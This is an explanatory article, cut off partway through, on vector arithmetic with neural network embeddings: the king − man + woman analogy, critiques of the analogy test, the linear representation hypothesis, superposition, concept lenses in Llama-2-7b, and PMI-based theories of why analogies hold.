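# Adding and subtracting concepts in neural network embeddings

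## What does it mean to add or subtract concepts?

A neural network computes with numbers, so it must first turn each word, sentence or image into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector that represents an item is its embedding. Adding or subtracting embeddings of the same length, entry by entry, sometimes gives a vector close to the embedding of another item that people recognise. The best-known example is king − man + woman, which is near queen in some models. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, found that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to Paris than to any other word. Researchers have since used this arithmetic to study how models work internally and to try to remove gender bias from them, but they still disagree about how much of what a model represents has this structure.

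### Embeddings and where they come from

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, an observation now called the distributional hypothesis. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach.

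The simplest embedding just counts those surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia of how often certain words appear near four others:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a small piece of an embedding. The full vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 entries, nearly all zero.

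Later embeddings are shorter and denser, and they come from training a network to predict text. Mikolov and colleagues used a model called Skip-gram, in which every word w has an input vector v(w) and an output vector u(w). Given a word w, the model assigns each possible neighbour c the probability

p(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Σⱼ exp(u(j) · v(w)),

where the dot is a measure of agreement between two vectors (defined below) and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training goes through the text and nudges the numbers in both sets of vectors so that the words actually found near w become more probable. The sum is expensive with a vocabulary of 692,000 words, the size in their main experiments, so one of their shortcuts replaces it with an easier task: telling a true neighbour from a handful of random words. After a billion words of news text, v(w) is the embedding of w, in this case 300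 numbers long. Nobody tells the model what a capital city is. Whatever the vectors encode about capitals comes from the company that the names keep.

Skip-gram gives each word one fixed vector. A transformer, the type of network behind current large language models, starts with a fixed vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and then recomputes it layer by layer, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. The university course page *Contextual Word Embeddings and Text Embeddings* gives the example of "play", which gets one vector when members of parliament play a role in a debate and another when girls play with dolls. The embedding of "Athens" in a transformer therefore depends on the sentence and the layer. Feucht, Wallace and Bau, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, extracted vectors for countries and capitals from the language model Llama-2-7b. They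 put "She travelled to" in front of each name, so that the model would treat it as a place, and took the internal vector at the name's last token.

### Closeness, projection and concept vectors

Saying that one vector is "near" another requires a measure of similarity. One such measure, the dot product, multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … It is zero when the vectors are perpendicular. However, it is biased towards long vectors, as Singh (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing*. Over the five columns of the table above, cherry · strawberry is 27,004 and cherry · digital is 19,879, so by this measure "cherry" is nearly as similar to "digital" as to "strawberry". The second figure is large only because "digital" has large counts.

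Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. On the same counts, it is 0.97 for cherry and strawberry and 0.02 for cherry and digital.

Projection measures how much of a vector x lies along a given direction v. The projection of x onto v is the vector ((x · v) / (v · v)) v, and when v has length 1 the amount is x · v. A concept vector (some papers call it a feature vector) is a direction in embedding space that stands for one concept. Projecting an embedding onto it measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of it should make the concept stronger. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding αv to x raises its dot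 product with v by α‖v‖².

The best vector for reading a concept may differ from the vector the model uses to store it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose a model stores cat as (1, 0) and happy as (1, 1), so that a text about a happy cat gets their sum, (2, 1). The dot product of this sum with the cat vector is 2 instead of the correct 1, because the happy vector adds 1. The dot product with (1, −1) is 1, because (1, −1) is perpendicular to the happy vector.

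### King and queen on two axes

Suppose an embedding has only two entries, one for gender and one for royalty:

- man = (1, 0)
- woman = (−1, 0)
- king = (1, 1)
- queen = (−1, 1)

Then king − man = (0, 1), which is royalty without gender. Adding woman gives (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1), which is queen. Equivalently, king − queen and man − woman are both (2, 0), so the four words are the corners of a parallelogram. Anything all four share, such as being human, would add the same amount to each and cancel out in the subtraction.

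Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the result of adding and subtracting them doesn't exactly match any word's embedding, so researchers look for the nearest word. The next section covers how often that word is the expected one. There is also usually no single entry reserved for gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that if you multiplied all the word embeddings by an invertible matrix and reversed the change in the next layer's weights, the model would behave identically. Gender in such a model is a direction that involves several entries at once, and researchers have to find it, for instance by subtracting the embedding of "woman" from that of "man".

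This kind of scrambling changes some of the measures above but not others. If we stretch the gender axis in the example tenfold, king becomes (10, 1) and queen becomes (−10, 1). King − man + woman still equals queen exactly, but the cosine similarity of king and queen falls from 0 to −0.98. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves equal differences, whereas only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines. Even so, much of the evidence for concept arithmetic is reported as cosines.

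### Three claims that go by the same name

"Adding concepts" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Sometimes the claim is that a sum acts like a union of properties. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine describing a scene that contains a duck and a capybara by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector. The sum is similar to both. Mikolov and colleagues found something of the kind in trained embeddings, where Russia + river is close to Volga River and Germany + capital is close to Berlin. They describe the sum as an AND, which sounds like the opposite of a union but isn't really: the more properties one piles up, the fewer things have all of them. Their AND applies to context, in that the sum favours neighbouring words which both "Russian" and "river" make likely. The two-axis example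 also shows where the union reading gives out. King + woman is (0, 1), because male and female lie at opposite ends of one axis and cancel, whereas a true union would keep both. (A sum also cannot record whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the other way round, a limit that gets its own section later.)

Sometimes the claim is that subtracting one embedding from another isolates a concept, as when king − man is said to give royalty. Whether this works depends on the pair. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes a concept's direction as the offset between items that differ only in that concept, but real pairs of words seldom differ in just one way. Kings also differ from other men in wealth and in the century that texts about them usually cover, and king − man may include those differences too. Averaging the offsets over many pairs helps if the unintended differences vary from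 pair to pair.

The most ambitious claim is that a whole embedding is a sum of concept vectors,

x = Σ aᵢvᵢ,

where each vᵢ is a concept vector and the coefficient aᵢ gives the strength of that concept in x, most coefficients being zero. If this holds, the behaviour of sums and differences follows by algebra. Adding two embeddings adds their coefficients. Subtracting one from another cancels every concept that both have in equal measure, and if only one coefficient differs, a multiple of a single concept vector is left. The reverse inference fails. The step from king to queen could match the step from man to woman perfectly while the rest of all four vectors was an unreadable tangle. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accordingly treats the difference form and the sum form as related but different, and Yao and colleagues go further, arguing that the field has a family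 of hypotheses where it usually speaks of one.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal vectors is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues popularised the phrase in 2022. Lee and colleagues count five papers that used it by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

The hypothesis that concepts are directions has a strong form (all the concepts a network uses are directions) and a weak one (some are), a distinction that Lee and colleagues credit to Lewis Smith. The strong form already has counterexamples. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. The weak form is very hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the concept in question.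 Lee and colleagues want researchers to name the model, layer, concept and data each time, and to state whether they mean that a linear formula can read off the concept or that the model also uses it to produce its output.

The result can depend on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear classifier reading the network's internal vectors could tell black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers asked instead whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

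### More concepts than dimensions

A vector with a few thousand entries can store more than a few thousand concepts, even if each concept needs its own direction. The number of exactly perpendicular directions is limited to the number of dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. Using nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition.

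Superposition causes interference between concepts, as an example in two dimensions shows. Put three concept vectors of length 1 in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a network that sets negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If two concepts are present, each with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network identifies the right two but at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors sum to zero and the network can't recover any of them. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely appear together, and most concepts rarely appear in the same sentence.

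Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements in small networks that they trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear what carries over to real ones.

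Garg and colleagues showed that on the order of k² log m dimensions suffice to represent m concepts if at most k are present at once and each must be readable by a dot product to within a fixed error. This number grows only logarithmically with the total number of concepts, but quadratically with the number present at once. The result establishes that a suitable arrangement of vectors exists, but not that training will find it.

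Superposition also makes the concept vectors hard to find, since there are more of them than dimensions and none has to line up with a single entry. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations (its internal vectors) as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. An encoder takes an activation and computes a coefficient for each dictionary vector, and nearly all the coefficients are zero. A decoder multiplies the dictionary vectors by those coefficients and adds them up. Training adjusts both, including the dictionary, so that the sum is close to the original activation while few coefficients are nonzero. Each dictionary vector is then a candidate concept vector, and a person or another language model has to find a description for it. The dictionary can't be checked directly against the true features of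 a real language model because, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) points out, those features are unknown.

### Three bodies of work on composition

Writers on this subject often cite three lines of research together, but only Wattenberg and Viégas's work is directly about sums of concept vectors. Jean-Philippe Bernardy and Shalom Lappin build language models that represent each word as a matrix and a phrase as the product of its words' matrices ("Unitary Recurrent Networks," in *Algebraic Structures in Natural Language*, 2023). Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick ask whether a trained network solves the parts of a task in separable subnetworks, and either answer is possible whether or not its embeddings add up. Wattenberg and Viégas start from the sum x = Σ aᵢvᵢ and ask how a network might combine feature vectors while preserving the relations between them.

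## Does king minus man plus woman give queen?

King − man + woman usually does not give "queen" if every word in the vocabulary counts as a possible answer. The nearest word is "king" itself, and "queen" comes second, as the Netherlands eScience Center (2019) pointed out on its blog. The famous result depends on a rule that excludes "king", "man" and "woman" from the possible answers. This rule made word embeddings look more regular than they are, though better measurements still find some of the regularity.

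### The analogy test

The example comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), which studied the word vectors that a neural language model learns in its input layer and reported that king − man + woman is "very close to" queen. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) turned the observation into a test of 19,544 questions. Each question gives three words and the model must supply the fourth, such as "big is to biggest as small is to what?" There are 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, the states of American cities, male and female versions of a word) and 10,675 about grammar (such as plurals, past tenses and comparatives). The researchers listed pairs of words by hand and combined them to make the questions, so 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions.

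To answer the question about "small", a program computes biggest − big + small and ranks all the words by their cosine similarity to the result. It then removes "biggest", "big" and "small" from the ranking, a step that Mikolov and colleagues mention only in parentheses. The top remaining word counts as correct only if it is exactly the expected one, so synonyms are marked wrong. Random guessing would score almost zero, since the vocabularies contain tens of thousands of words or more.

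Mikolov and colleagues compared four kinds of model, all trained on the same 320 million words and all with 640 numbers per word:

| Model | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW (predicts a word from its neighbours) | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram (predicts the neighbours from a word) | 55% | 59% |

A larger Skip-gram model, with 1,000 numbers per word, was trained on six billion words of news and answered 66% of the meaning questions and 65% of the grammar questions correctly. Averaging the difference vectors of ten example pairs, instead of using one pair, raised the best models' scores by about ten percentage points. Some of the mistakes are understandable. For example, given copper and its symbol Cu, one model correctly matched zinc with Zn and gold with Au, but matched uranium with plutonium.

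The averages hide large differences between relations. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) tested the same questions on Skip-gram embeddings trained on web pages and Wikipedia, and accuracy ranged from 13% to 90% across relations. It was high for capitals and comparatives but low for currencies and for turning adjectives into adverbs, so both factual and grammatical relations had high and low scores.

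### Allowing the question words as answers

Linzen also ran the test without excluding the question words as possible answers. For questions of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?", the nearest word to the result was the third word (here "king") 93% of the time and the second word ("woman") 5% of the time. The right answer was therefore nearest at most 2% of the time.

Accuracy does not fall as far in other embeddings. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, used the widely shared vectors that Google trained on news text, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21% when they allowed the question words as answers. It fell from 75% to 47% with a variant of the method that multiplies and divides cosine similarities instead of adding and subtracting them. Most of the wrong answers repeated the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman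 is to king", and a few repeated the third, as in "short is to shorter as new is to new".

Linzen argues that building the rule into the solver makes the solver's success poor evidence about the geometry of the embeddings, though he grants that no sensible person would answer "king" either. If the step from man to woman is the same as the step from king to queen, as claimed, then taking that step from king should lead away from king.

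The rule can also remove correct answers, such as "split" as the past tense of "split" or Singapore as the capital of Singapore. Nissim and colleagues point out that the rule makes it impossible to get "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", which matters for claims about gender bias.

### Why the nearest word is "king"

The arithmetic starts at king and adds d, the vector from man to woman. Reaching queen exactly would require adding d′, the vector from king to queen. If d and d′ are equally long, the result is closer to queen than to king only when the angle between them is less than 60 degrees, which means their cosine similarity is above 0.5. At exactly 60 degrees, king, queen and the result form an equilateral triangle.

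Real difference vectors for the same relation are seldom close to parallel. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured them in the Google News embeddings using the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The average cosine between two difference vectors of the same relation was about 0.3 for inflections, such as plurals and verb endings, and lower for other kinds of relation. If two difference vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, adding the first to the starting word of the second pair gives a point at distance 1 from that word and about 1.18 from the target, so the starting word is closer.

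Why, then, does the target so often come second? Fournier and colleagues split the score into parts. Ignoring the lengths of the vectors, the similarity between the landing point and queen is

(king + d) · queen = king · queen + d · d′ + d · king.

The last term is the same whichever word we compare with the landing point, so it doesn't affect whether "queen" ranks first. The middle term measures whether the two steps agree, which is what the test was supposed to measure. The first term measures only how similar "queen" is to "king". In the Google News embeddings, the first term was large and the middle term was almost always smaller. So once the rule has removed "king", a word very similar to "king" has a good chance of ranking first, whether or not the steps are parallel.

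Linzen's explanation emphasises cases where the step is small, and *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) likewise argues that a singular and its plural are so similar that subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. Fournier and colleagues think this can't be the reason, because if one singular is close to its plural, other singulars should be close to theirs, and a short step would be enough to reach them. They also found that the difference vectors were about as long as the word vectors themselves. They think the steps are long enough but point in directions that differ too much.

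### Right answers without the arithmetic

If similarity to the third word does much of the work, a method that skips the subtraction should also get many questions right. Linzen tried several such methods, all with the question words removed:

- Ignoring the first pair and picking the word nearest to the third word got 70% of the plurals right. For "banana is to bananas as dollar is to what?", it just takes the nearest neighbour of "dollar".
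- Taking the step in the wrong direction, by subtracting the difference vector where the method calls for adding it, still got 45% of the plurals.
- Leaving out only the first word, and looking for a word similar to both the second and the third, did better than the nearest-neighbour method in 10 of the 14 relations.

Averaged over relations, the full arithmetic scored 60% in one set of embeddings, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour and 31% for the method that leaves out the first word. The full arithmetic always beat these alternatives, so the subtraction contributes something, but how much varies. The alternatives did poorly on superlatives (bad to worst), so success there is better evidence of a consistent step than success on plurals.

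Comparing models by their overall score can therefore rank them in the wrong order. Linzen trained three sets of embeddings that differed in how many neighbouring words the model considered. The set trained on the two nearest words on each side had the lowest overall accuracy, 53%, but the largest lead over the nearest-neighbour method, 42 points. By the logic of the test, this set gave the most evidence for consistent difference vectors.

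Reversing the questions also tests whether the steps are consistent. The step from Greece to Athens is the step from Athens to Greece with its sign flipped, so steps that are consistent in one direction are consistent in the other. But when Linzen reversed the questions, accuracy fell from 90% to 53% on well-known capitals and from 69% to 17% on American cities and their states. The drop for cities has an additional explanation, since many cities share a state. If Chicago and Springfield both reached Illinois by the same step, they would have to be the same point. This doesn't explain the drop for capitals, because each country is paired with one capital. Across relations, the change in accuracy tracked the change in the nearest-neighbour method's accuracy (a correlation of 0.72).

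Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same dependence on similarity in the subtraction method and in two other methods that perform better. They rejected difference vectors both as a benchmark and as a model of how embeddings represent relations. According to a 2025 survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, accuracy declines as the words in a pair become less similar.

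Some relations could not pass the test even with perfect embeddings. "Possible" and "impossible" are opposites of each other, so a single step called "opposite" would have to lead from each to the other. That step would have to equal its own negative, which only a step of length zero does. A bad score on such a relation is therefore little evidence of what the model has learned. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared the parallelogram model with people's judgements of how similar two relations are. They found that the parallelogram model captured some relations better than others, and they attributed deeper limits to the geometry of vector spaces in general.

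### Are the difference vectors parallel?

Embeddings may still have consistent difference vectors. The critics showed that the analogy test is poor, and a poor test can miss a real pattern as easily as it can exaggerate one. Fournier and colleagues therefore measured consistency directly, by computing the cosine between every pair of difference vectors for a relation.

However, a high average cosine doesn't show that the embeddings encode which capital belongs to which country. If all the countries lie in one region of the space and all the capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, even the step from France to Beijing.

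To deal with this, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the second words of the pairs, so that France might go with Beijing and China with Ottawa, and computed the cosines again. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine drawn from the true pairs is higher than one drawn from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that the true pairs are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and a score of 1 means that they're always more parallel. These are the results for the Google News embeddings:

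| Type of relation | Accuracy, question words removed | Accuracy, question words allowed | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (plurals, verb endings) | 69% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Word formation (prefixes, suffixes) | 16% | 1% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| World knowledge (capitals, animal sounds) | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
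| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 6% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Inflections do have a shared direction, since the offsets within true pairs are clearly more parallel than those within shuffled pairs. But the cosines between the true offsets are too low for the arithmetic to work without the exclusion rule. The same embeddings can have a pairing consistency of 0.85 and an accuracy of 10% because a shared direction can be easy to detect statistically and still make up a small part of each offset.

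World knowledge comes out much worse, which is awkward given how often people illustrate the idea with capitals. Most of the agreement between those steps survives shuffling. When the researchers matched words from different relations of this type, the average cosine even rose to 0.26. The standard test nevertheless ranks world knowledge above word formation, where the true pairs are more distinct from the shuffled ones. (Accuracy on world knowledge doesn't fall when the question words are allowed. This is probably because the set includes relations such as things and their colours, where two things in a question can have the same colour and the right answer is then a question word.)

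The two measures also rank the embeddings differently. Numberbatch, which combines word vectors with an external database of general knowledge, scored only 36% on inflections in the standard test, against 69% for the Google News vectors. But its pairing consistency was 0.92, the highest of the six sets of embeddings compared. Fournier and colleagues concluded that researchers should drop the analogy test and report pairing consistency instead. However, pairing consistency is a weaker test. It detects whether a relation has a shared direction, but a score above 0.5 doesn't mean that adding the direction to a word will produce the right word.

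### The same arithmetic inside a language model

Fournier and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found a pairing consistency of only 0.51 for world knowledge, barely above chance. But they used its fixed token vectors, before any layer of the network had processed them. Many words don't have a single vector of their own at that stage. *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) gives the example of "patrolling", which a model may receive as "pat" followed by "rolling". Models seem to assemble the meaning of such a word at its last token, so Feucht and colleagues took their vectors for Llama-2-7b from that position in later layers.

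With these raw vectors, the arithmetic had an accuracy of 47%. Feucht and colleagues suspected that irrelevant information was interfering. A model's vector for "boat" has to represent what a boat is, but also that the word is a singular noun, has no capital letter, starts with b and rhymes with "coat". In Athens − Greece + China, the country and capital parts may combine correctly to give Beijing, but the first letters give A − G + C, which has nothing to do with B. If the vectors encode spelling strongly enough, the result can be far from Beijing even though the relation between countries and capitals is regular.

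To filter out the spelling, Feucht and colleagues used parts of the model that already do something similar. A transformer moves information between words through attention heads. Each head determines which earlier positions to read from and transfers some of their information to the current position. Two matrices determine what it transfers. The value matrix V compresses the vector at the earlier position, and the output matrix O converts the result into something the head can add at the current position. Their product, OV, therefore acts as a filter, and multiplying a word's vector by it gives what the head would transfer if it attended to that word alone.

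Some heads specialise in copying. To find them, Feucht and colleagues used prompts like "I hear the cardinals! I hear the", where the model is likely to repeat "cardinals", a word it receives as two tokens, "card" and "inals". They took one head's output at a time and inserted it into a run on another text that doesn't contain "cardinals". If this made "card" more likely as the next token, the head was copying tokens, and they call it a token induction head. If it made "inals" more likely one position later, the head was probably copying the whole word, and they call it a concept induction head.

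A translation experiment supports the idea that the second group carries meaning. Feucht describes taking the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt for translating the word for boat from Japanese to Chinese, and inserting them into a prompt for translating the word for cloud from Spanish to Italian. The model then tended to produce "barca", the Italian for boat. Across such cases, it produced the inserted concept almost 40% of the time, close to its accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese.

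For the arithmetic, Feucht and colleagues added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads to get one large matrix, which they call the concept lens:

L = Σ OV (summed over the 80 heads).

The researchers multiplied every word's vector by L and then checked whether L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China was nearest to L·Beijing. L sums heads from different layers, so the model itself doesn't perform this operation in one step. The researchers justify the sum by its success in earlier work, and suggest that it may work because the middle layers of a transformer represent information in similar ways. They built a token lens from the token induction heads in the same way.

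The concept lens raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model does when prompted with five worked examples and a sixth to complete. The concept lens also beat the alternatives on family words such as uncle and aunt.

The token lens did better on relations that change a word's spelling. For code − coding = dance − dancing, Feucht and colleagues report about 80% with the token lens and about 30% with raw vectors. Noun plurals worked with either lens, presumably because "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling. Verb endings, as in "search" and "searches", worked only with the token lens. That ending makes the verb agree with its subject and hardly changes its meaning.

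To test whether the choice of heads mattered, the researchers summed the OV matrices of all the attention heads in the model. This control did worse than the specialised lenses on most of the 14 relations from Mikolov and colleagues, but not on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives. Results on a further set of tasks were mixed, and many failed outright, such as matching a letter with a word that begins with it. Many words begin with R, so this relation has the same problem as the one between cities and states.

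Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the prefix "You will have to pay in", possibly because a word like "real" doesn't look like a currency on its own. For well-known capitals, leaving out the prefix improved accuracy slightly.

The old exclusion rule doesn't affect these scores. Feucht and colleagues mention that wrong answers were often one of the words in the sum, so those words must have been allowed as answers. But the only candidates were the words in the task itself, such as the countries and capitals on the list, rather than the model's whole vocabulary, which makes the task easier than it was for Mikolov and colleagues. The paper also reports only nearest-neighbour accuracy. A comparison with shuffled pairs would help to distinguish a true link between China and Beijing from a general gap between countries and capitals.

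### A subspace or a change of scale?

The paper's title refers to "subspaces", meaning that the regular structure occupies a limited set of directions within the full space. The evidence for this is a little indirect. With 80 heads, the concept lens has full rank, so it doesn't discard any direction completely. In a January 2026 talk, Feucht acknowledged that the lens therefore can't be projecting onto a true subspace.

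The researchers tested how many directions the arithmetic needs by setting all but the strongest of the lens's directions to zero. Accuracy held up with 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, so a small part of the space is enough, but removing the rest didn't improve accuracy beyond what the full lens achieved.

Full rank also makes the lens invertible, so it can't make unequal difference vectors equal. It does change cosines, as stretching the gender axis did in the king and queen example. It can change which word is nearest by shrinking the directions in which Athens − Greece and Beijing − China differ and stretching those in which they are similar. The raw vectors already contained the regularity, but their cosines gave too much weight to spelling and other features.

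A negative result on raw vectors is hard to interpret, since the structure may be present in a few directions but obscured by the others. A positive result after a transformation also calls for some caution, because a researcher who tries enough matrices will eventually find one that makes the analogies work. That objection mostly doesn't apply to Feucht and colleagues, who chose the heads in earlier work for their ability to copy words and never fitted the lens to the analogies. Still, all of these results come from one model, Llama-2-7b, from 2023.

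There is also some evidence that language models use such steps themselves. Feucht and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT2-Medium by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, in which later layers produced a vector that made the model name a country's capital. Adding it to the representation of Poland made the model output "Warsaw". Feucht and colleagues speculate that this vector may be the same as the difference Athens − Greece under the concept lens, but they haven't tested this.

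## Why would training make concepts add up?

Skip-gram is trained to tell a word's true neighbours from random words, two words at a time. It is not trained on analogies, which involve four words that may never appear together. The usual explanation is that this training makes the dot products between vectors approximate logarithms of probabilities. Subtracting one word's vector from another's then amounts to dividing one probability by another, and an analogy holds to the extent that two pairs of words have the same ratios. There are several theories of when this happens, all of which rely on assumptions that real text violates to some degree.

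### From neighbours to ratios

Suppose that training supplies k random words for every true neighbour. A word w and a context word c then appear as a true pair at a rate proportional to p(w, c), the probability that they occur near each other in the text. They appear as a random pair at a rate proportional to k p(w) p(c). The odds that a given pair is a true one are therefore p(w, c) / (k p(w) p(c)). Skip-gram uses v(w) · u(c) as its estimate of the logarithm of these odds, so if training could fit every pair perfectly, the result would be

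v(w) · u(c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] − log k.

The logarithm of p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg derived the equation in 2014. A perfect fit would generally need far more than 300 numbers per word, so the equation is only approximate for real embeddings.

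PMI can also be written as log [p(c | w) / p(c)]. When we subtract "man" from "king", both p(c) and log k cancel:

(v(king) − v(man)) · u(c) = log [p(c | king) / p(c | man)].

The difference vector thus encodes, for every context word, how much more likely that word is near "king" than near "man". Here are some invented counts, each out of 10,000 words found near the word on the left:

| | throne | he | bread |
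|---|---|---|---|
| man | 10 | 400 | 50 |
| king | 200 | 400 | 25 |
| woman | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| queen | 100 | 40 | 30 |

"Throne" appears 20 times as often near "king" as near "man", "he" appears equally often near both, and "bread" appears half as often near "king" as near "man". The ratios are the same for "queen" and "woman". Their logarithms are about 3.0, 0 and −0.7. So the vector king − man − queen + woman has a dot product of zero with the context vectors of "throne", "he" and "bread".

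If this is true of every context word in the vocabulary, and the context vectors span the space (no direction is perpendicular to all of them), then king − man − queen + woman must be zero, so king − man + woman is exactly queen. The argument also works in reverse, so equal ratios are necessary and sufficient. The inventors of GloVe, another method for making word embeddings, conjectured this in 2014. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved it for Skip-gram with a perfect fit.

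Real counts are messier, partly because words have several meanings. A "queen", for example, can also be a bee. If "bee" occurs once near each of "man", "woman" and "king" but 40 times near "queen", the woman-to-man ratio for that context is 1 and the queen-to-king ratio is 40, so their natural logarithms differ by 3.7. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "open is to closed as high is to low", which makes sense to people but is unlikely to hold in an embedding because all four words have many meanings. We shouldn't expect the ratios to match exactly across a whole vocabulary, which fits the low cosines between real difference vectors (about 0.3 for inflections).

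### When does a sum stand for two words?

Ratios explain differences, but sums need a separate argument. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) bases one on paraphrase. There, "king" paraphrases the pair "man" and "royal" if p(c | king) = p(c | man, royal) for every context word c. That is, each word is as likely to appear near "king" as it is where "man" and "royal" both occur.

If we ignore log k for the moment, adding the vectors for "man" and "royal" adds their PMI values:

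PMI(man, c) + PMI(royal, c) = log [p(man | c) p(royal | c) / (p(man) p(royal))].

A single vector for the pair should instead have the value log [p(man, royal | c) / p(man, royal)]. The two expressions are equal if "man" and "royal" are independent in two ways:

- Over the whole text, they occur together as often as chance predicts, so that p(man) p(royal) = p(man, royal).
- The same holds near any given context word c, so that p(man | c) p(royal | c) = p(man, royal | c).

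Under these conditions, adding the two words' vectors gives the vector that a word with the contexts of both would have. If "king" paraphrases the pair, the sum is the vector for "king". This gives a precise meaning to Mikolov and colleagues' description of the sum as an AND.

Independence is an odd assumption here, because people usually combine words that go together. Allen and Hospedales therefore keep the discrepancies in the equation as explicit error terms, one for an imperfect paraphrase and one for each kind of dependence. Skip-gram adds another error, because the sum of two word vectors contains −log k twice, while a single word's vector contains it once.

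Analogies can hold under weaker conditions than sums. Writing king − man + woman = queen as king + woman = queen + man puts two words on each side, so log k cancels. "King" and "woman" also don't have to be independent, as long as they depend on each other in about the same way as "queen" and "man" do. This may be why researchers can find consistent differences between words whose sums mean nothing in particular. Allen and Hospedales computed the error terms for the king and queen example in one small corpus, and the total error was smaller for "queen" than for other words. But they didn't test systematically whether the theory holds in practice, as Ethayarajh and colleagues point out.

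The theory also implies that a word's vector can be near the sum of a pair's vectors even if the word does not paraphrase the pair. A paraphrase's vector will be near the sum if the dependence errors are small. But large errors may also cancel by chance, or disappear when training compresses a table with tens of thousands of columns into a few hundred dimensions.

### Why "tax rate" is easier than it should be

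Tian, Okazaki and Inui (2015), in *The Mechanism of Additive Composition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that combining vectors works best for highly dependent words. They asked how well the average of the vectors for "tax" and "rate" approximates the vector that "tax rate" would get from counting the neighbours of the whole phrase. They wanted such an approximation because most two-word phrases are too rare to have reliable counts of their own, even when both words are common.

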